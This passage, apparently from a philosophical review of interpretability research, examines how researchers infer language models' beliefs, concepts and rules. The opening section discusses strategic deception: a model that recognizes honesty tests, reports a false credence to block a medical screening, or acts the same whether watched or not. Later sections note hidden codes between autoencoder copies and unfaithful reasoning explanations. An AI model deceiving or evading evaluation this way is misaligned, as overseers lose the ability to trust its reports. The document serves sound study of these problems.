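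Varying the setting can also show why a system misleads someone. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it whines in the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably following a learned trigger. Researchers can check this by testing whether anything else about the user affects its answers.

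However, these tests work because neither the dog nor the model is trying to pass them. Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve something. A sufficiently capable deceptive system would be extremely difficult to distinguish from an honest one by its behaviour. Asking it more questions won't help much, because it would have the same reason to lie again.

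A dishonest model that recognizes a test of honesty can pass it, which is a serious objection to relying on behaviour alone. By Friedman and Duede's own standard, such a test is severe only if a dishonest model would almost certainly fail it. Models already seem able to recognize some tests, as Gemini did when it guessed that safety researchers had written the MASK prompts. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may change their behaviour when they detect observation, but treat this as a further question for test design.

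A coherent set of answers can't rule out strategic deception either. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that a patient has kidney disease, but its goal is to prevent the screening. It could report 0.04 and make every decision as if that were its credence. Smolin and Wilder's method would then infer a z of about 0.04 and predict the model's decisions very accurately, even though its actual credence was 0.6.

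To infer a werewolf's beliefs in the game of Werewolf, an interpreter would need to see the nights as well as the days. During the day, a werewolf talks and votes like a villager who is wondering who the werewolves are. An interpreter who saw only the days could predict much of this behaviour by ascribing a villager's uncertainty to her. At night, the werewolves vote together on whom to eliminate, and her vote makes sense only if she knows who they are. The night is informative because she has to act on her real beliefs to get what she wants, and the villagers aren't watching.

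For AI systems, the closest equivalent is a task in which a system makes false statements to people but has to act on different beliefs to succeed. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about agents because an agent that uses tools can do things that contradict what it says. But they expect such cases to be hard to label, because a contradiction may come from confusion or a learned habit rather than a plan. An interpreter also has to know what the system wants to tell which actions would reveal its beliefs, and a system that suspects it is under observation may behave the same way when it appears to be alone as when it is openly watched.

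Researchers can't simply replace behavioural evidence with a probe of the model's internals. To test whether a deception detector works, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and at present they get those labels largely from behaviour. Friedman and Duede are therefore right that behaviour has to come first. But a detector validated only on deception that was evident from behaviour may still miss deception that isn't, and researchers would have no labelled example to reveal the mistake.

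## Giving human names to a network's concepts

Smolin and Wilder chose the proposition that a patient has kidney disease, then inferred how confident a model was in it. Truth probes also start from sentences that a researcher has written. But a model may sort patients or statements by categories that the researcher hasn't thought of. To find such categories, interpretability researchers often start with a pattern in the model's activations and look for a name that fits it.

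### From a pattern to a label

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a language model's activations. She collects the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, and all of them are French reports of court cases. She could name the direction "French", "court cases" or "French court cases". To choose, she uses each name to predict how active the direction will be on new passages, such as an English court judgment and a French recipe. If the recipe activates it and the judgment doesn't, "French" is the best of the three names. She can also strengthen the direction while the model answers a question in English. If the model switches to French, it probably uses the direction to choose its language.

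In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung is association, the second is the effect of an intervention, and the third is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A name that predicts when a feature is active shows only an association. Strengthening the feature gives evidence on the second rung, but only about the prompts and the kind of change that the researcher tried. If an edit makes a model refuse more requests, for example, she can't conclude that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit would work on a new kind of request.

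### Sparse autoencoders

Networks seem to represent far more features than they have units, so researchers need a way to find the directions in the first place. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary of directions. Let h be the activation, d₁, …, dₘ the directions, each of length 1, and f₁, …, fₘ the amounts of each direction, which can't be negative. The autoencoder computes the amounts from h and then builds

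ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

(Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts the directions, and the way the autoencoder computes the amounts, to minimize

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second pushes most of the amounts to zero, and λ sets how strongly.

The penalty affects which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose that a network represents red things along (1, 0) and square things along (0, 1), and that a red square produces the activation (3, 3). A dictionary with one direction for red and one for square can rebuild this activation with amounts of 3 and 3, for a penalty of 6λ. Adding the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) allows it to be rebuilt with a single amount of about 4.24, for a penalty of about 4.24λ. If red squares are common in the data, the penalty therefore favors a "red square" feature even though the network represents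 red and square separately.

Human concepts such as colours, shapes or French don't appear in these formulas and are introduced when someone labels the features. There are usually too many features for people to read, so one language model writes a description of each feature based on the passages that activate it. A second model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The descriptions are limited to what the first model can put into words, and researchers pay more attention to features with clear descriptions.

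A good score on this test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that automatic labels can score well even on networks with random weights. This can happen because text itself has structure. A random network still responds to the word "court" in much the same way each time, so a feature that picks out this response will get an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing about courts.

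Researchers who train a larger dictionary on the same activations often find that one feature has split into several narrower ones. Many take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features, but Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one correct description. Similarly, Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a set of features by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for the purpose at hand. This is a good answer when the features in the two dictionaries are compatible, as "square" and "red square" are, but it is less helpful when two descriptions can't both be true.

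### What the Othello network represents

Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, is the best-known case of researchers using the wrong categories. The probes that accurately classified squares as black, white or empty had an extra layer. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got about a fifth of the squares wrong. This suggested that the network represented the board in a nonlinear way.

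Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg tried different labels, classifying each square as empty, "mine" (occupied by the player about to move) or "yours" (occupied by the opponent). With these labels, linear probes were right more than 99% of the time.

To see why the labels matter so much, let x be +1 if the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of the piece is then x × t, with +1 for black:

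| Player to move (t) | Owner of the piece (x) | Colour (x × t) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | Black (+1) |

If the activations contain x and t, a linear probe can compute only a score of the form ax + bt + c. The scores for the two black rows add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white rows. A correct probe would need positive scores for both black rows and negative scores for both white rows, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A probe with an extra layer can multiply x by t, so it can convert the network's categories into the researcher's.

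Li's probes were therefore accurate about the board, but part of the computation happened in the probe. The other categories are useful to the network because it predicts the moves of both players. A move in Othello is legal if it traps the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, so the network can apply the same rule on every turn if it tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

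The edits that Li's team made to the activations couldn't show which categories the network used, because on any single turn, changing a piece from black to white is the same as changing it from one player's to the other's. Telling the two descriptions apart requires comparing turns. Adding a direction that stands for black should make the piece black on every turn, while adding one that stands for the player about to move should make it black on Black's turns and white on White's. Nanda's team successfully steered the network by adding directions of this second kind to the activations.

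Even the improved label, "mine", may imply that the network has a point of view. A player would call a piece "mine", but the network predicts moves for both sides and doesn't play for either. "Belongs to the player about to move" fits the same evidence without that implication.

This isn't a reason to avoid human categories. In Othello, the better category was just as human as the one it replaced. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that linguists have identified many real patterns in language, and that anyone explaining how a language model handles sentences will have to use the linguists' terms or reinvent them. They cite evidence from probes and interventions that language models contain hierarchical sentence structure in a form that carries over between languages. Their argument seems right for models trained on human sentences, because the sentences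 contain the patterns. It gives less reason to expect human terms to fit a network trained on something else.

### Decoding activations into sentences

A feature's label is a word or phrase that applies to the feature in general. Some newer tools instead describe a single activation in ordinary sentences. The activation oracles described earlier learn from questions with known answers, such as questions about the prompt that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this limits the oracles' training to cases where researchers can find out what an activation encodes.

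Their own method has no such limit. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce h again. Training rewards both for bringing the reconstruction ĥ close to h. If h̄ is the average activation, the score is

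1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. Their trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The description can get a high score without being true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they began by training both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of text passages. This gave the verbalizer human vocabulary, along with a style that persisted through the rest of training.

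The two copies could still develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "Norway" whenever an activation was about Korea, and the reconstructor learned to respond accordingly, the score would be as high as if the verbalizer had written "Korea". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on spelling or word order. But a paraphrase or translation of "Norway" still refers to Norway, so all three tests could miss the code in my example. The code resembles Davidson's scheme in which "Rome" refers to an area south of Rome, since a consistent change at both ends leaves the result the same.

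Comparing the descriptions with the original text would reveal this code, and it does reveal many smaller errors. For example, the description of an activation from a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about the theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

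Researchers can't check claims about what the model is thinking against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried interventions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and the description gave "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model dropped "rabbit" about half the time, usually ending the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

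That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Their second case is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and again added the difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or with a random vector added instead. Since "penalty" doesn't name an odd number, the edit seems to have changed something the model used to choose a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this a belief about the situation. The evidence for that is limited to one artificial task, but "reward" does seem to describe whatever they changed well.

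### Verbalizable representations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that the model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. For a layer ℓ, it uses the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at one token and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Each entry in J_ℓ measures how much a small change in one number at layer ℓ changes one number at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts so that the result would reflect what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than how one prompt happens to use it. They then multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives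 a ranked list of tokens.

For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it ranked highly in the lens at intermediate layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this, a similar swap put the matching answer first 70% of the time.

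These directions account for little of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues first found a vector for each of many concepts by a separate method, then split each vector into a combination of a few of the lens's directions and a remainder. The combination typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet it had a large effect when they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped only the combination for another sport's. The new sport was then among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead.

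The model also uses information that it isn't ready to put into words. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

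In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were. Changing those numbers changed the model's answer, but the same change didn't affect where it broke its lines.

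### Whether a decoder can report what language lacks

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two words, and the reader has to realize that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues also found readouts they couldn't interpret. They don't know whether these come from noise in the method, from concepts without a one-word name, or from meanings they failed to recognize.

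A decoder that writes sentences can describe most concepts that have no name. English has no single word for a line of text between 37 and 43 characters long, for example, but a short phrase describes it. A concept that no phrase of reasonable length captures would be harder. The verbalizer has to write something, so it will presumably write the nearest description that helps the reconstructor, and that description may look as clear as a correct one.

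The reconstruction score gives partial warning that a description is incomplete. If a description recovers 70% of the variance, the remaining 30% may include content that the verbalizer couldn't express, but it may also be noise or something that a better verbalizer could have described easily. The size of the gap also doesn't show how much the missing content matters. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, only a small share of a concept's variance was responsible for most of its effect on the model's reports, so a small unexplained share could also be important.

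A decoder could instead refer to a content without describing it, for example by listing 50 inputs that produce the same pattern. People often learn new concepts this way. However, the 50 examples will share many properties, and a reader who lacks the concept may pick the wrong one, just as seeing rabbits didn't settle for the linguist what "gavagai" meant. She would have to test her guess on further inputs. The decoder would then have helped her learn the concept without translating it into terms she already had.

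### How several algorithms can fit one network

Naming individual features is usually a step towards explaining how the network computes its answers. Researchers may propose an algorithm and then look for the activations that correspond to each of its steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might add a and b first, or b and c first. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the network's behaviour alone which one it uses.

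An interchange intervention can test whether a network that computes a + b + c adds a and b first or b and c first. A researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7), then copies the activations that seem to represent a + b from the second run into the first. If the network adds a and b first, it should now compute 9 + 3 = 12. To test the other algorithm, she instead copies the activations that seem to represent b + c. If the network adds b and c first, it should compute 1 + 12 = 13. An algorithm that passes many such tests is a good candidate for what the network does.

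To run the test, the researcher needs a mapping that specifies which activations represent a + b. The mapping might pick out a few units, a direction, or something much more complicated. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The basic reason is that activations usually preserve enough information to recover the whole input. A powerful enough mapping can recover a, b and c, carry out the proposed algorithm's steps, and then produce activations that make the network give the required answer. Such a mapping passes the test for b + c even if the network never computes b + c.

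Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice, testing language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The models couldn't do the task because they were untrained, yet with a sufficiently flexible mapping, an algorithm for the task passed 100% of the interchange tests.

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated mappings. In the same year, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. This is a more technical version of Quine's indeterminacy,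 in which the evidence includes every activation and weight.

### Restrictions on the mapping

Researchers can rule out many of these rivals by allowing only simple mappings, usually linear ones. In the Othello case, the difference between the two sets of labels became visible only because of this restriction. The claim that networks store their features as directions can't fully justify the restriction, because much of the evidence for that claim comes from methods that look only for directions. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction to linear mappings, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a better fit.

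A better justification is that each part of a layer begins by multiplying its input by a set of weights, so it can read off a direction in one step. If extracting a variable takes a large separate network, the next layer probably can't use that variable directly. A reasonable rule would be that the mapping shouldn't compute more than the rest of the network could from the same activations. This rule would still allow some nonlinear mappings, since later layers also contain nonlinear steps, and it isn't clear how many of those steps to allow.

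Researchers can also check a mapping by applying the same procedure to a network with random weights. If the procedure succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping fails this check because it also succeeds on networks with random weights.

New inputs can help decide between two descriptions of what a network has learned when the descriptions predict different behaviour. Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions from examples like "The boy is happy", which becomes "Is the boy happy?" It may have learned to move the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause. These rules agree on every short example, but for "The boy who is smiling is happy" the first rule gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Futrell and Mahowald report that McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks,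 an older design, learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. Although "main clause" is a term from human grammar, using it to describe what a network learned gives a prediction that tests can contradict.

New inputs can't distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer, such as the two ways of adding three numbers, or between concepts that never vary independently. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method for finding concepts from changes in a text. If the topic changes whenever the sentiment does, the method will find a mixture of the two. They recommend that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit their evidence equally well. For the Othello network, the set would include "mine" and "belongs to the player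 about to move" but not "black".

### Having a concept

A chess program may lack the concept of a fork even if a researcher has shown that one of its features is active when there is a fork on the board and that no other simple name fits the feature as well. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, but few people would say that it has the concept of smoke.

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Williams and colleagues recommend her work as a guide for choosing probes and interventions. If a chess program's fork feature is also active in some positions without a fork, it might be misrepresenting those positions, or it might represent something broader, such as any double threat. Misrepresentation is more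 plausible if the program then plays to win a piece and loses one instead.

These are conditions for representation, and a concept seems to require more. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a thinker must be able to combine concepts freely. On his view, someone who can think that *a* is F, and who has the concept of being G, must also be able to think that *a* is G. Someone who could not even consider whether John is tall or whether Harry is happy would lack the concepts needed to think that John is happy.

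Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the model answered each as if the prompt had mentioned China. But across 16 such tasks with countries, animals, months and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may lack general concepts of small numbers, but Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

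The lens doesn't show how the model combines its concepts either, so researchers can't use it to tell which propositions the model represents. A model might also have concepts that don't appear in the lens, because the lens finds only what the model is ready to say. People, similarly, can recognize a face or picture a movement that they couldn't easily describe.

How much combination a concept requires depends partly on the definition of "concept", but researchers can test for particular combinations. The chess program's feature might be active only when the program can fork its opponent, and its only effect might be to make that move more likely. The label "fork" would then predict the program's attacks very well, but someone who used it to predict the program's defence would wrongly expect the program to avoid moves that let the opponent fork its pieces.

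## Deciding which reasoning standards a network follows

A chess program may give up its queen whenever its search finds a forced checkmate. This fits the rule that search results count for more than the value of the pieces, but the program may do it without having that rule as a standard. People who say that a system follows a rule can mean any of three things:

- Conforming: the system's answers are the ones the rule gives.
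- Computing by the rule: the steps that produce the system's answers match the steps of the rule.
- Treating the rule as the standard of correctness: the system counts departures from the rule as mistakes, including its own departures.

A child who has memorized the times tables gives answers that conform to multiplication up to 12 × 12, but she doesn't calculate them. An adult who says that 7 × 8 is 54 doesn't conform, but multiplication is still her standard if she adds up seven eights, gets 56 and corrects herself.

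New cases test whether a system conforms to a rule beyond the examples it has already seen. Probes and interventions test whether it uses the rule to compute its answers. To find out whether the rule is its standard, a researcher has to see what the system does when it recognizes an error. She should also object to some correct answers, because a chatbot that changes its answer after every objection is following the user rather than the rule.

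### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that no record of past answers determines which rule someone was following. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply his argument to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus:

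x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, so perhaps you should have answered 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you made "plus" mean addition and not quus.

You could reply that you were disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 36 + 59 is 85. If her dispositions determined her rule, she would be correctly computing some other function, when in fact she is adding badly. Her dispositions explain her answers without determining which answers are correct by her own standard.

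Kripke's own answer is that a community's practice of correcting people makes one way of applying a rule correct. Barman and colleagues think this helps less with language models, because a benchmark is an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. That is a fair point about benchmarks, but users also correct chatbots in conversation, and developers use some of that feedback in later training, so a chatbot isn't entirely outside such a practice.

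An interpreter who relies on humanity charity would ascribe addition, because we would have extended the examples that way. For a network, this ascription is partly a guess about how its training makes it generalize. A researcher can test the guess by asking the network for 68 + 57, but the sceptic can then move the threshold from 57 to some number the researcher hasn't tried.

In practice, networks sometimes behave as if there were a threshold. Barman and colleagues report that models were close to perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but that their accuracy collapsed just past that range. People also make more mistakes on longer sums, but someone who adds by a rule should get worse gradually, as she loses her place or forgets a digit. The sudden failure is therefore good evidence that the models weren't computing by the general rule, though it doesn't show what they would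 have accepted as a correction.

### Addition modulo 113

If every possible input to a task can be tested, the sceptic can't move the threshold beyond the tested cases. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 60 and 70 make 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a researcher can check them all. The network trained on 30% of them, which left almost 9,000 pairs as new cases.

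At first, the network memorized the training pairs and did badly on the rest. It conformed perfectly to addition on the pairs it had seen, but overall it conformed to something more like quus. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began getting nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

A complete table of correct answers shows that the network adds, but not which number each symbol stands for. Suppose that each symbol stands for twice the number we take it to stand for, modulo 113. The network's answer that 60 and 70 make 17 then means that 7 and 27 make 34, which is also true. This works for every pair, since doubling two numbers doubles their sum. Davidson's reinterpretation of "Rome" illustrates a similar indeterminacy.

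Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network computes its answers. It treats numbers as angles, as on a clock face, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 300° + 90° is one full turn plus 30°. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The steps are:

1. Turn a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b into cos(wb), sin(wb). This places every number on a circle.
2. Combine the pairs to get the angle of the sum:
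   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Do this for several values of k, add up the results for each c, and choose the c with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high. The network in the main experiment used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, roughly −2.

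A formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions clearly worse, and keeping only those five reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. The network therefore seems to use the trigonometric rule to compute its answers, not merely to give answers that fit it.

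The training history shows why answers alone wouldn't have been enough. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's error hardly changed on either the old pairs or the new ones, even though the trigonometric mechanism was gradually replacing the memorized answers.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2026) distinguish three kinds of understanding that a network's mechanisms might support. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Factual understanding connects things that happen to be related in the world. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorized facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. The change in this network fits that last description well, but a network can have principled understanding in this sense without treating anything as a mistake.

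### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks that give the same answers to all 12,769 questions may still compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two slightly different network designs on modular addition, using 59 in place of 113. They concluded that one learned the algorithm above, which they called the Clock, and the other learned a new one, which they called the Pizza.

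A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between a and b. For any given sum, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which thin slice of the disc the midpoint is in. The scores for a possible answer c are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to 1 when a and b are near each other on the circle and close to 0 when they are on opposite sides. On a clock face, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, so the network can't tell these pairs apart by their midpoints, although their sums differ. It makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, compared with 91.4% with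 three.

Their evidence came partly from how strongly each network favoured the correct answer. In one network, this strength depended heavily on the difference between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When each circle was analysed separately, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Networks that give the same answers can therefore differ in how strongly they favour them, and researchers can use these differences as evidence about the procedure each network follows.

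In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this. They examined hundreds of networks, as well as the trained ones Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed Clock network arranged its inputs in the same disc as the Pizza network, and its units also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally, and that networks of both designs learn the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already described the two as versions of one method, related to a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions this kind of unified account but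 still lists the Clock and the Pizza as different solutions.

The disagreement is partly about how alike two computations must be to count as the same algorithm. Described coarsely, both networks place numbers on circles and find the answer that fits best. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the finer description, because only that description includes the factor for opposite numbers.

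A network trained on human text can conform to the same kind of rule in a more familiar way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. The model finds the month four months after October with a mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition, rather than by going round a circle of 12. It first adds 10 and 4 to get 14, then converts 14 to 2, which is February.

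None of this shows that a network trained only on modular addition has addition as its own standard. That network gives one answer and stops, so it has no opportunity to detect a mistake. During training, gradient descent changes the weights after a wrong answer, but the researchers' labels determine which answers are wrong, so the standard is the researchers'.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

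A language model can also explain its answers, so researchers can compare the explanation with the mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is 88 to 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

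The kind of reason log that Chalmers proposes would link the answer to the estimate and the last digit, but not to carrying. The model's explanation is false as an account of how it got the answer. This isn't very surprising, because the model's training text contained many explanations of carrying and no descriptions of the model's own mechanisms. It could learn to add and to explain addition without any connection between the two.

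The two paths are also an example of what Beckmann and Queloz call parallel mechanisms, where a model handles one task by several routes at once. They consider this one of the ways language models differ profoundly from human thinkers. People who add 36 and 59 may also estimate the sum as a check, but they usually know they are doing so.

People can be wrong about their own reasoning too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly tended to choose the rightmost pair. When asked why, they cited reasons such as quality, and almost all denied that position had made any difference.

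These shoppers' standard for good stockings seems to be quality, even though a pair's position on the right influenced their choice. They would presumably be embarrassed to learn of this influence, and they would still look for quality next time. A person's standard can therefore differ from what caused her choice, and her mistaken explanation may express the standard quite well.

Carrying could similarly be Claude's standard for addition even though it plays no part in producing the answer. But the comparison with the shoppers is imperfect, because position is a bad reason to prefer a pair of stockings, whereas an accurate enough estimate and a correct last digit determine the sum. Claude would have no reason to reject its own mechanism if it could examine it. We also know from the rest of the shoppers' lives that they care about quality, while the explanation of carrying may be only something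 Claude has learned to write when asked how to add.

The two methods agree when both work properly, so a researcher would have to introduce errors to tell which one is the model's standard. She could show the model this working: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, then 3 + 5 = 8, and add 1 because 9 is an odd number, which gives 95. The total passes both the estimate and the last-digit check, but the reason for adding 1 is wrong. If the model objects to that step, it is judging the work by more than the answer.

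She could also interfere with the last-digit path until the model outputs 96, and then ask it to check its work. If it carries the 1, gets 95 and withdraws its first answer, then carrying is the standard by which it corrects the mechanism it normally uses. If it alters the carrying steps to reach 96, carrying is probably just its way of describing sums. The model may instead accept any method that agrees with counting, as most people do, in which case its standard is addition itself rather than either method.

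### Written reasoning as evidence

Claude described carrying only after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and since each new token depends on the earlier ones, the written steps can help produce the answer. This makes them better evidence than a later explanation, but a step can come before the answer without contributing to it. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which accompanies the addition research, describes a maths problem where Claude settled on the final number and then found steps that led to it.

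In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models mention what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning models they tested mentioned the hint in only a minority of these cases.

Barman and colleagues instead gave models a rule and asked them to show every step. The rule adds two numbers digit by digit from the right, keeping track of the carry. Qwen3-32B got 90 sums out of 100 right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. A single slip makes a whole sequence incorrect, so the model may have mostly followed the rule for some of the other 66 and made an error in writing it down. Even so, it must have either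 reached the right totals another way or recovered from its slips.

A similar gap appeared in word problems. Two models of different sizes solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the problems directly. When they had to write a general formula for one problem and then apply it to another with the same structure, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. Applying the formula also became harder with larger or more awkward numbers. The bigger model found the correct formula for 191 problems and applied it correctly to 181 of the matching ones, but to only 90 when the numbers were much more extreme. These models are well behind the best ones of 2026, which may apply rules much more reliably. Still, the results show that a correct answer, and even a correct statement of the rule, can be poor evidence that a model used the rule.

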